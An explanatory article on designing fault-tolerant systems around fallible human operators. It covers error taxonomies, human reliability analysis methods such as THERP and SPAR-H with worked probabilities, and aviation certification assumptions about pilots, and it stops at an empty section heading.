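# Human Error as a Design Input: Fallible Operators in Fault-Tolerant Systems

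## What does it mean to treat the operator as a component that can fail?

A fault-tolerant system keeps working, or stops without doing harm, when one of its parts fails. Engineers design such a system by listing what can go wrong (a sensor sticks, a wire breaks, a computer halts), then adding spares, checks and alarms until no likely item on the list leads to an accident. Most of these systems have a human operator, who can also fail. Treating the operator as a component means adding human failures to the list and designing for them.

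How much this changes depends on who the operator is. When an airliner's autopilot disconnects in cruise, the US rule on autopilots, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a light and a sound that the pilots can tell from every other cockpit warning. A pilot has to take manual control at once, according to the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US aviation regulator's guidance on meeting that rule. Many airliners are allowed to depart with the autopilot out of order, according to SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, an article for flight crews. A disconnect is usually a minor event for a crew that is awake and in front of the instruments, but it becomes a problem if nobody notices it.

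A person with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas makes too little insulin, is asleep at three in the morning when an automated insulin delivery system (a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose) detects low glucose and sounds an alarm. *Defective Awakening Response to Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes* (Schultes, Jauch-Chara and colleagues, 2007) notes that low glucose at night is frequent in this disease and can be fatal. Yet the wearer often sleeps through the alarm, which may disturb a partner more, according to the review *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*. On an engineer's diagram, the two systems look alike because each has an alarm and a human who responds to it.

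### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose that a pump wearer is about to eat 16 grams of carbohydrate and types 61. The mistyping is the fault, the stored value of 61 is the error, and the overdose is the failure: at one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the pump delivers 6.1 units where 1.6 would have done. If the pump compares the entry with the wearer's usual meals and asks for confirmation, the wearer may correct it, and the error disappears before any failure occurs. (Psychologists and safety regulators call the mistyping itself a "human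 error", so the word changes meaning between the two literatures.)

The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A fault from outside a system, as the wearer's is for the pump, usually does harm only when it meets a fault already inside the system, called a *vulnerability*. A pump that accepts 61 without a check has a vulnerability. So "user error" and "design flaw" are often both correct explanations of an overdose.

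Avižienis and colleagues define *fault tolerance* as avoiding service failures when faults are present. A system does this by detecting errors and recovering from them. Which faults it can tolerate depends on its *fault model*, the list of ways its designers assume its parts, including people, can fail. Two identical computers protect against a broken chip, since chips tend to break independently, but not against a software bug that both share.

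Human-made faults have their own branch in this taxonomy, which includes omissions (not acting when one should) and commissions (acting wrongly), whether malicious or not. Non-malicious faults are divided into accidents and *incompetence faults*, which are made by people who lack the professional competence for the job they have undertaken. Telling the two apart may take a board of inquiry or a court. The incompetence category fits an unqualified technician, but it fits a newly diagnosed patient poorly, because the patient did not seek the job of running an insulin pump and no profession has certified them for it. If the job needs skills that ordinary patients lack, whoever designed it is at least partly at fault.

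### How a person fails, seen from outside

Engineers describe a failing part by what comes out of it, whatever the reason inside. The same descriptions work for people.

The simplest failure is no response. A sleeping wearer doesn't respond to an alarm, just as a dead sensor sends no signal. Wearers who are awake may also ignore alarms. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Of the 515 who used automated insulin delivery, 187, or more than a third, reported that they often or always ignored alarms. This figure needs caution because only 18% of the people invited responded, and the question did not separate alarms for dangerously low glucose from alarms for a lost connection.

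An operator's response can also be correct but late. In *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, an interview study, a 14-year-old recalled sleeping through the first alarm and waking only when the device sounded a louder one. In hardware, this would be a timing failure. A content failure is a wrong value, as when someone types 61 instead of 16 or a pilot dials in the wrong altitude.

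Operators can also err by acting when no action is needed. A wearer hears a warning that glucose is about to fall and eats something, although the pump has already stopped the insulin, and glucose ends up too high. In the survey by Everett and colleagues, 34% of automated-delivery users said they often or always overcorrected low glucose, by eating or by taking too little insulin, and 17% said they often or always overcorrected high glucose by taking too much insulin. Ignoring some of the alarms may therefore have been harmless or even beneficial.

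Designers like parts that fail in one known way, such as a valve that springs shut when it loses power. People do not fail so predictably. Someone wearing a medical monitor may sleep through one alarm and overtreat in response to the next, and a louder alarm helps only with the first problem.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

To prevent a failure, a designer needs some idea of its cause, which its outward form does not supply. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses that human failure is not random. The usual scheme for classifying it starts with three levels of performance distinguished by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. Skill-based action follows practised routines, rule-based action applies a stored rule to a familiar problem, and knowledge-based action means reasoning through a new situation. The psychologist James Reason built on these levels in *Performance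 levels and error types*, a chapter of his book *Human Error* (1990). Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a plan, whereas in a mistake the plan itself is wrong. Violations are a separate category, in which a person deliberately departs from a rule. The table gives an invented example of each kind from both settings.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Insulin pump | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Right plan, wrong action | Types 61 grams for 16 | Turns the heading knob when meaning to change the speed |
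| Lapse | Right plan, forgotten step | Eats without announcing the meal | Forgets to arm the approach mode |
| Rule-based mistake | A familiar rule in the wrong situation | Eats sugar at every low-glucose warning, even when the pump has stopped the insulin | Re-engages the autopilot after a disconnect, the usual remedy, when a bad sensor caused it |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Faulty reasoning in a new situation | Blames lunch for high glucose when the infusion tube has a blockage | Settles on the wrong explanation for an unfamiliar set of warnings |
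| Violation | Knowing departure from a rule | Keeps an infusion set in for extra days to save supplies | Skips a checklist to save time |

Experience changes the mix of errors people make but does not eliminate error. *Understanding human failure*, a sheet from a British safety toolkit, notes that slips, lapses and mistakes happen even to the best-trained people. According to *Human Performance*, a patient-safety teaching page from the Josie King Foundation, performance moves from the knowledge-based level towards the skill-based level as expertise grows. A veteran pilot on a routine flight would probably make more slips than reasoning errors, and a new pump user would probably make many of both.

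The kind of error also affects the chance of correcting it. People repair faults as well as cause them, so a fault model that counts only the errors they make is too pessimistic. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a simplified calculation in which a person who gets a task wrong 5% of the time and fails to recover from 5% of those errors has a final failure rate of 0.25%. This holds only if recovery is equally likely whatever the error. A high recovery rate is plausible for slips, since someone who meant to type 16 can see that 61 is wrong. But a person who has misunderstood the situation checks the result against the same misunderstanding. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips and thought that they could go unnoticed for long periods.

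Almost all violations in surgery are well intended, according to *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, and many are workarounds needed to get the job done. They can still do serious harm; one of the paper's examples is a surgeon who keeps operating despite knowing about a hole in a glove. If many users skip the same step, the designer should probably examine the step before blaming the users. No single remedy deals with every type of error, according to *Managing human reliability*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum. A confirmation screen, for example, may catch a slip, but someone acting on a wrong belief will simply confirm the action.

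### Four jobs for one person

So far, the discussion has treated the operator as one component. In practice, a person may fill four different roles in a system, sometimes within the same hour.

- **Source of information.** The person supplies what the machine cannot sense. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*, an introduction for general doctors, explains that wearers still need to announce meals because injected insulin acts slowly. An algorithm that waits for glucose to rise starts too late.
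- **Actuator.** The person carries out what the machine has worked out, as a pilot does who steers by hand to follow guidance cues on a display.
- **Controller.** The person both decides and acts: a pilot flying without the autopilot, or a wearer choosing a mealtime dose.
- **Backstop.** The person is there to notice that the automation has failed, and to take over or correct it.

These jobs can follow one another quickly. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm that detects a failing infusion set, the part that carries insulin under the skin, and alerts the wearer to check it. The wearer must first act as a backstop by taking the alert seriously, then as an actuator by fitting a new set.

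An operator's reliability at one task is a poor guide to their reliability at another. The Federal Register (1999), the US government's journal of rules and notices, recounts an incident that accident investigators took up in 1991. An airliner was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew saw failure lights for the navigation system. They checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank to the right. It lost some 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered it, and they landed with nobody hurt. The investigation found that an autopilot failure could roll an aircraft into a bank very slowly. The pilots noticed the bank late but then saved the aircraft, so a single reliability figure for "the crew" would describe neither their monitoring nor their flying.

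The pump wearer's reliability also varies, but in a different pattern. Someone who weighs bread at noon and enters the grams correctly is a good source of information, but may be unable to catch a fault twelve hours later, when asleep. Each entry in the fault model therefore has to specify the task and the conditions as well as the person, and assigning it a probability is a further step.

### "The user will follow the manual"

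Makers describe how each job should be done in a manual, a checklist or a training course. A designer who relies on the user to follow the manual is making an assumption about a component, just like assuming that a valve will not stick. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the less one system provides for another's failures, the more it trusts the other system. They add that this trust may be unthinking or unwilling.

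Aviation regulators state their assumptions about the pilot explicitly. The eCFR rule forbids an autopilot to cause hazardous deviations even when it malfunctions, assuming that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. Under the FAA guidance, recovery in tests of a malfunction in cruise should not begin until three seconds after the point of recognition. On approach, where pilots watch more closely, the delay is one second. These numbers are useful because they are specific enough to dispute. But the delay is counted only from recognition, and the same guidance says that a slow sideways motion in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant period unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert. A crew could therefore meet the three-second assumption and still begin its recovery with the aircraft already in a steep bank.

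Breast screening offers a good example of an assumption about procedure that may be false. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied a tool that marks suspicious features on X-ray films. In the procedure that best fitted the tool's purpose, the expert reads the films alone, then looks at the computer's marks and reviews the judgement. If readers do this, a cancer escapes detection only when both the human and the machine miss it, and the two act as separate safeguards. But nothing in the set-up prevents a reader from looking at films and marks together from the start, which is quicker, perhaps without being aware of it. The machine's output may then bias the reader, so that an unmarked area gets less attention. One also cannot assume that a reader's failure rate measured without the computer still holds with the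 computer present. Strigini and colleagues turned to a model with weaker assumptions, which needs separate figures for how often the reader fails when the machine has succeeded and when it has failed.

When such an assumption is false, every part of the device may work as specified while the system is less safe than its designers calculated. Dependability engineers call this a lack of *fault assumption coverage*, meaning that the faults that occur in use differ from those the designers assumed. Avižienis and colleagues name three responses to a component that is not dependable enough. Designers can improve it, for example by training the user further, depend on it less, or add some other means of tolerating its failure. The 14-year-old who slept through her first alarm had a device that used the last two. It stopped the insulin without waiting for her to respond, then sounded a louder alarm.

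## How do engineers put a number on human error?

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) reports that human error is a root cause of 60 to 87% of airline incidents and 65 to 85% of those at commercial nuclear plants. These percentages are of little use to a designer because they leave out every occasion on which someone did the same task correctly, or made the same error and corrected it in time. To decide how far a system can rely on its operator, the designer needs the chance of failure per attempt, called the *human error probability*. A value of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred attempts.

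Engineers estimate these probabilities using human reliability analysis. The field began in the 1950s with studies of errors in aircraft weapons systems at Sandia, a US national laboratory, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), an earlier version of the same course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The nuclear power industry later became its main user. A risk assessment of a reactor combines the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and power supplies. In many accident sequences somebody also has to notice a problem and act on it, so the assessment must include the probability that the person fails to do so.

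### From a task to a probability

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983. In an early NRC procedure, before calculating anything, the analyst visits the plant, walks or talks through the job and breaks it into steps. For example, "open the valve" may involve finding the right instruction, finding the right valve, turning it and checking that it moved. Each step becomes a fork in a tree, with one branch for success and one for failure.

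The analyst then looks up each step's base probability in the handbook. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites several of these values, including three for the same operator with different hardware. The probability of error is 0.001 when the operator has to select a clearly labelled valve set apart from the others. An unclear label raises it to 0.01. It is 0.05 for a control that works the opposite way from what most people expect.

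A full THERP analysis takes a lot of training and time. SPAR-H, a simplified method that dates in its current form from 2005, does away with the catalogue of tasks. The analyst decides only whether the person has to work out what is happening (a diagnosis, with a base value of 0.01) or carry something out (an action, 0.001). A task that needs both gets the sum, 0.011. The analyst then multiplies each base value by eight performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely. For a diagnosis in a running plant, the multipliers cover these ranges:

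| Factor | Most adverse level | Most favourable level |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Failure certain if there is too little; 10 if barely enough | 0.01 |
| Stress | 5 | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | 10 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | 50 | 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | 50 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Failure certain if unfit; 5 if impaired | 1 |
| Work processes | 2 | 0.8 |

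Plain multiplication can produce nonsense. An inexperienced operator (10) facing a highly complex problem (5) under extreme stress (5) would have an error probability of 0.01 × 250, or 2.5, and no probability can exceed 1. So when three or more factors are worse than normal, the analyst uses a correction. If N is the base value and M is the product of the multipliers,

error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

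which gives 0.72 here and stays below 1 however bad the conditions.

### One diagnosis, three levels of experience

Suppose several alarms sound at once in a control room and the operator has to work out the cause under extreme stress. The operator has a normal amount of time and adequate procedures, and nothing else is unusual. Only the operator's experience varies. The SPAR-H column below follows from the multipliers above. The THERP column uses that method's fixed value of 0.25 for a skilled operator making a diagnosis under extreme stress, and the factor of two that Boring and Blackman give for a novice in the same situation.

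| Operator | SPAR-H | THERP |
|---|---|---|
| Highly experienced | 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.25 ("skilled") |
| Normal experience | 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.25 ("skilled") |
| Inexperienced | 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.5 ("novice") |

Both methods estimate that a novice fails half the time, but they disagree about the expert, who fails one time in four according to THERP and one time in forty according to SPAR-H. Experience therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2 in THERP and 20 in SPAR-H, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on trained staff. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that THERP is more cautious here. They point out that performance under extreme stress varies widely and that there are few data on it, partly because it is hard to justify putting people under such stress for an experiment.

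The agreement about the novice isn't strong confirmation either. SPAR-H's experience levels are based on THERP's figures for skilled and novice operators under stress, with adjustments made by judgement, so both estimates could share any mistakes in THERP's figures.

The SPAR-H multiplier for inexperience also depends on the type of task. For an action it is 3, so under the same stress a novice fails with a probability of 0.015 and an expert with 0.0025, a sixfold difference. The method therefore predicts that beginners will have more trouble understanding a problem than carrying out a known remedy, which fits the distinction between knowledge-based and skill-based performance in the previous section.

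The 1995 version rated training separately. A newcomer with good training got a multiplier of 1, the same as a normal operator, while an experienced operator with poor training got 5. The current version puts experience and training on a single scale, so an analyst has to decide where a well-trained beginner belongs. In this example, that decision moves the answer from 0.05 to 0.5.

Even the correction formula has an odd effect. Suppose the novice's problem is also moderately complex, which carries a multiplier of 2. There are now three adverse factors, so the analyst has to apply the correction, and the error probability comes to 0.5025. The added complexity barely changes the novice's chance of error because the correction starts to apply at the same time. The second digit of these probabilities means little.

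### Why a second checker is worth so little

A second operator can catch the first one's mistakes, but engineers can multiply the two error rates only if the operators fail independently. If each misses a wrong valve setting once in a hundred times, independence would mean that both miss it once in ten thousand. But the second operator probably has the same training and reads the same misleading label, and may also trust the first to have done the job properly.

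THERP represents the dependence between two people's errors with five levels, each with its own formula, and SPAR-H uses the same formulas. Each formula gives the probability that the second person fails once the first has failed, where N is the second person's error probability without any dependence. The figures are for two people who each have an error probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | Formula | Second fails, given that the first has | Both fail |
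|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Each formula is a weighted average. Under high dependence, there is a 50% chance that the second person fails simply because the first did and a 50% chance that they work independently. Their probability of failure is therefore half of 1 plus half of 0.01, or 0.505. This checker catches about half of the first person's errors, which is still useful but far below the 99% that an independent checker would catch.

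Training the checker also helps little when dependence is high. If training cuts the checker's own error probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability that the checker fails after the first person has failed drops only from 0.505 to 0.5005. Reducing the dependence from high to low, without the training, brings it down to 0.06. A second person who comes later and does not know the first person's answer may therefore catch more errors than a better-qualified one who watches the first person work. The same reasoning applies when one of the two checkers is a machine.

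To choose a level of dependence in SPAR-H, the analyst considers whether the two tasks share a crew and a location, whether they are close together in time, and whether the second comes with new cues. The analyst assigns complete dependence if the same crew performs the second task in the same place a moment later, even with new cues, and low dependence if a different crew performs it at a later time. Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns, because the third failure in a sequence must be treated as at least moderately dependent and the fourth as at least highly dependent.

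Applied literally, this scheme would assign no value to a confirmation screen on an insulin pump, because the same person looks at the same screen a few seconds later. That is about right when the user has a mistaken belief, but too low for a slip, which the screen can catch.

### How much credit can an operator get?

The *credit* for an operator's action is the amount of risk reduction that a safety case may claim for it. In nuclear plants, the main limit on credit is time. Under the 30-minute rule, a convention that Boring and Blackman trace to the International Atomic Energy Agency, operators should have half an hour before they are required to act. Automatic systems have to cover that half hour, and in some plants they cover far longer.

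THERP's estimates for diagnosing an abnormal event help explain the convention. The probability of failure is 1 within the first minute, 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes, 0.001 within an hour and 0.0001 within a day. SPAR-H takes its base value for diagnosis from the 30-minute point. Time matters more than any other favourable condition on the list. Ten extra minutes after the first twenty reduce the probability of failure as much as replacing a novice with an operator of normal experience.

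These times apply to a crew that has to work out what has gone wrong with a reactor. A pilot, by contrast, can usually respond to an autopilot disconnect in seconds, because the warning has one familiar meaning and calls for one practised response. A time limit for human action therefore applies to a particular kind of task, and using it in another industry requires new evidence.

Sometimes an analysis should give the operator no credit. SPAR-H sets the error probability to 1 if there is too little time to act or the operator is unfit for duty. An analyst applying it to a sleeping pump wearer would presumably rate the wearer "unfit" and give the alarm no credit, at least until there was evidence that it woke people.

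Analysts also limit the credit they give crews for correcting their own errors. Boring and Gertman describe the cause-based decision tree, a method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power companies' research body. Its trees estimate the likelihood of eight ways in which a crew can fail to understand a situation, such as not noticing an indicator or misreading an instruction. A crew may later recover because someone reviews the decision, a new shift arrives or an outside team looks at the problem. As a general rule, the analyst credits only the most certain of these, particularly when less than an hour is available. Self-review counts for only two of the eight failures, overlooking information and skipping a step in a procedure, which are both errors of attention. It earns no credit when a crew has misinterpreted an instruction. ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, simply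 assumes that one error in ten goes uncorrected.

Without limits like these, the arithmetic soon gives implausible results. With every factor in the SPAR-H table at its most favourable level (ample time, an obvious diagnosis, an expert operator and excellent procedures, displays and work processes), the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or one failure in a million diagnoses. No plant will ever record enough diagnoses to check that. Analysts therefore also want a minimum value that applies however good the conditions are. EPRI designed its decision trees partly to set such a minimum for a companion method, which estimates how likely a crew is to miss a deadline. Boring and Gertman consider that method overly optimistic when time is not short.

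### Where the multipliers come from

Most of the adverse multipliers in SPAR-H come from THERP. SPAR-H's developers judged which THERP task best matched each level. The 1980 draft of THERP lists its sources as nuclear plants, simulators, process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks and expert opinion.

Boring and Blackman acknowledge gaps in the data behind the multipliers. THERP had no ready way to represent good conditions, so the developers used expert judgement to extend the scale below 1, and most of these multipliers have no direct link to data. The developers also knew of research on crew communication, but none that linked it to error rates. They reasoned that a crew that communicates badly is like a crew without training or procedures, so they gave poor crew dynamics, later part of "work processes", the same multiplier of 10.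 Revisions have since cut it to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. For an operator unfit for duty, they first chose 25 as a cautious guess and later replaced it with certain failure.

They also concede that the factors may not be independent and may not combine by multiplication. This is a bigger problem than a wrong value for one factor. Inexperience, for example, probably makes a complex problem more stressful, so an analyst who multiplies separate scores for experience, complexity and stress may count the same difficulty three times. The product may also be too low, if stress disables the reasoning that a novice depends on.

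Users have found other difficulties. *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014) proposes changes to the definitions, levels and multipliers of six of the eight factors, based on a literature review and interviews with consultants who had applied the method. The definitions matter because two analysts who understand "high stress" differently will get different answers even from a perfect table.

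The NRC's current method, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), draws on a much wider body of evidence. For its data report, the NRC did a large-scale literature search and sorted operating experience and human-performance studies, from nuclear power and other fields, into 27 tables, 20 of which record how different factors affect performance. The agency plans to add data as they become available. The tables make it easier to trace a number back to a measurement, although a laboratory study of how interruptions affect typing, for example, still needs some interpretation before it applies to a reactor crew.

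IDHEAS also combines factors differently. In its version for assessing events and plant conditions, a few factors, such as how familiar the situation is, set the base probability, and the analyst adds the effects of the others instead of multiplying them. If one factor would raise the probability fivefold and another tenfold, multiplying gives 50 times the base probability, while adding gives 14 times (the original 1, plus 4, plus 9). With a base probability of 0.01, the resulting failure probabilities are 0.5 and 0.14. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for this choice.

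### Comparing predictions with real crews

Nuclear operators train in full-size simulators, so researchers can stage an emergency and see what crews do. In the 1980s EPRI observed 117 kinds of human interaction at six US plants and collected more than 1,000 data points. According to Boring and Gertman's summary, the results supported a strong relationship between the time available and the chance that a crew responds, at least when time is limited, but did not support the additional factors the researchers had proposed. The study is some of the best evidence for the emphasis on time, and it is also a reason to be wary of long lists of other multipliers.

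Later studies tested the methods. In an international study, analysts predicted how crews at Halden, a research centre in Norway, would perform in simulated accidents, and experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. According to the NRC, after a pilot phase to develop the design, the comparison covered nine actions in accidents where a steam generator tube ruptures, then four in accidents where the plant loses its feedwater supply.

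A poor prediction in such a study could come from the method or from the people who applied it. The US study that followed made it possible to separate these causes by having more than one team use each method. Four crews of five licensed operators ran scenarios on their own plant's simulator, and nine teams of analysts made predictions. If two teams using the same method disagree, the method cannot be the whole explanation. According to the NRC, the comparison exposed parts of the methods that analysts can apply in different ways and with different results, so a human error probability depends partly on the analysts who estimate it.

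Neither design can establish that a probability of 0.01 is correct. If all four crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 crews in a row succeeding, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Simulator studies can still show whether a method identifies which tasks are difficult and why. To test this, the US researchers recorded how many crews failed at each action, what the crews did and which factors drove their performance.

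### Is error a property of the operator?

Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a section on "The Human as a System Component". Critics of human reliability analysis think it goes wrong by treating people this way. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whose argument Kelly and Boring summarise for their students, contrasts an old view, that people are unreliable and their errors cause accidents, with a new one. In the new view, an error is a symptom of deeper trouble and is systematically connected to people's tools, tasks and surroundings, and finding it is the start of an investigation. Workers are always balancing safety against other goals, such as efficiency, so what looks afterwards like a failure may have been a reasonable compromise.

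Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, goes further and argues that erring is not a separate process with a rate of its own to measure. In his view, people get through the working day by constantly adjusting to circumstances, and the same adjustments produce both successes and failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects altogether to the focus on components. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an accident can happen even when every part has met its specification. A list of failure probabilities would not include such an accident.

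Some evidence supports the critics. In a review of 37 operating events at nuclear plants, which Kelly and Boring reproduce, incorrect operator actions appear seven times among the errors that directly set off or worsened an event. Among the errors already present before an event, design deficiencies appear 19 times and inadequate maintenance practices 17 times. An analysis of only the operator's actions would miss most of the human contribution. Kelly and Boring also concede that people do not age like machine parts, which tend to fail when new or worn out. A person's reliability rises and falls within a single day. Boring and Gertman add that the methods have not traditionally dealt with severe damage, missing information or a crew's ability to improvise. All three mattered at Fukushima in 2011, where the crews lost every instrument in the control room.

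Practitioners can reply that their methods already use shaping factors to treat error as a product of circumstances. One of SPAR-H's multipliers even comes from CREAM, a method of Hollnagel's own. EPRI's decision tree for misleading information, for example, covers cases where an instrument reading does not match what the procedure tells the crew to expect. If the procedure warns them that this can happen, the probability of a misunderstanding is 0.003. Without the warning, it is 0.01 if they have practiced the situation in a simulator, 0.1 if they have had only general training, and 1 if they have had neither. The tree does not consider the crew's character, and nearly all of the risk depends on what the designers and trainers provided.

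This answers Dekker's objection better than Leveson's. The tree can show that a missing warning is dangerous, but only because someone had already thought of the misleading instrument. The accidents Leveson describes arise from interactions that nobody listed, and no adjustment to the multipliers will reveal them. The designer needs a different kind of analysis to find them, one that looks for unsafe combinations of individually correct actions.

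A calculation that leaves out the operator still assumes that the operator always succeeds or always fails. The founders of the field claimed less for their numbers than some later users have. Swain and Guttmann thought them adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and working practices, and for rough comparisons between plants. Boring and Blackman say that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid estimates, and they advise analysts to check the results against a plant's history and the opinion of people who know the work. A base value that is wrong by a factor of ten matters a great deal if the safety case depends on the operator failing less than once in ten thousand attempts, but it may not matter to a designer deciding whether a clearer label is a better investment than a second checker, since it affects both options.

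## What can a trained pilot be relied on to do?

Nuclear analysts assign probabilities to operator errors, but the people who certify airliners do not. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US guidance on showing that an aircraft's systems are safe, says that estimating how often crews make errors is not currently feasible. A manufacturer may still rely on pilots to deal with many failures. It has to argue that an ordinary qualified crew would notice the problem and could handle it, so the argument depends on what counts as such a crew. In complex situations, the manufacturer may have to test that argument in a simulator or in flight.

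### A component with a specification

EU rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the US, the FAA convenes a Flight Standardization Board for a new model. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) describes the board's job, which is to specify the minimum training, checks and recent practice that pilots need, and whether they need a new type rating (the qualification to fly a particular model). Pilots then have recurrent training and checks, and simulators are realistic enough for them to rehearse emergencies.

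*Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, lists the assumptions behind the US rule on cockpit equipment, 25.1302, and its European counterpart. According to this list, a cockpit designer can assume that the pilots are qualified, have trained on the equipment in front of them, have met the legal requirements for rest and health, and are sitting in their normal seats. But the designer must also assume that these healthy, rested and alert people will make errors.

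The specification thus limits the conditions in which a pilot works but gives little indication of how often the pilot will succeed. Of the performance-shaping factors described in the previous section, it keeps experience, training, procedures and fitness for duty near their normal levels. It has much less effect on stress, complexity and the time available, which depend on what breaks and when.

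The specification is also less uniform than a data sheet for a valve. Cardosi and colleagues interviewed ten FAA staff about the boards and found that procedures varied by chairperson. The interviewees valued this flexibility because it lets a chairperson match the amount of testing to the complexity of the aircraft. But Cardosi and colleagues saw little reason to expect consistent decisions without more standard procedures and criteria.

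The specification also includes a second pilot. Rutten and colleagues call cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions, one of the cornerstones of flying with a crew, because it catches slips, lapses and mistakes. The second pilot also notices if the first falls ill. A simulation study they cite suggests this takes 90 seconds on average. The second pilot can see closing eyes, sweating or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. But the two share training and many instruments, so their errors are not independent.

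### All of the credit or none of it

The rule on aircraft systems, 25.1309, ties the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. The FAA guidance gives these limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
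| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

A catastrophe must also never result from a single failure, however rare.

On this scale, a failure is more serious if it overloads the pilots and less serious if they can correct it. To claim the less serious rating, a manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft provides the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The corrective action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. If the action meets these conditions, the analysis may assume that the crew will take it. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

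So a crew action gets either full credit or none. The FAA guidance adds some protection by advising manufacturers not to use pilots as a substitute for sound design, and to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all.

Regulators have good reason to avoid error probabilities. GAMA tells its members to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how often a crew will make an error, or the sequence of events around it. A manufacturer may try a numerical approach under 25.1302 if it can show that the method is valid, but that would be hard. By the arithmetic of the previous section, showing that crews fail less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 consecutive successes.

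But an analysis that leaves out the crew's error rate still depends on it. Suppose a failure destroys the aircraft if the crew does nothing but is only "major" if they respond. The scale permits a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the fatal outcome to once in a billion hours, the crew must fail to respond no more than once in 10,000 times. If they fail once in a hundred, fatal accidents will be a hundred times as frequent as the scale permits. A manufacturer whose system fails much less often than the limit can tolerate more crew errors, but it can't tell from the analysis how much margin it needs.

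Rule 25.1302 requires equipment to help the crew manage, as far as practicable, the errors that pilots can reasonably be expected to make in service. GAMA's examples include forgetting to retract the landing gear, moving the flap lever one notch instead of two, and turning a knob the wrong way. Pressing a button on the ceiling when the right control is a knob in front of the pilot would not count as a reasonably expected error. Manufacturers need to analyze the expected errors on paper as well as in tests, because a rare error may never appear in a test, and warning the pilots about it would change how they behave.

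GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time. This works for a slip with a knob, but it could miss cases where one false reading leads a crew to make several errors. The rule also leaves out malice, recklessness and errors of skill in hand-flying. Leaving out hand-flying errors is odd, because many failures require the crew to fly by hand. According to FAA (2022), a committee advised the agency to consider including such errors, and to base safety analyses on several ways of failing and on the skills crews can be expected to have. The FAA replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and standards.

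### How quickly pilots notice a failure

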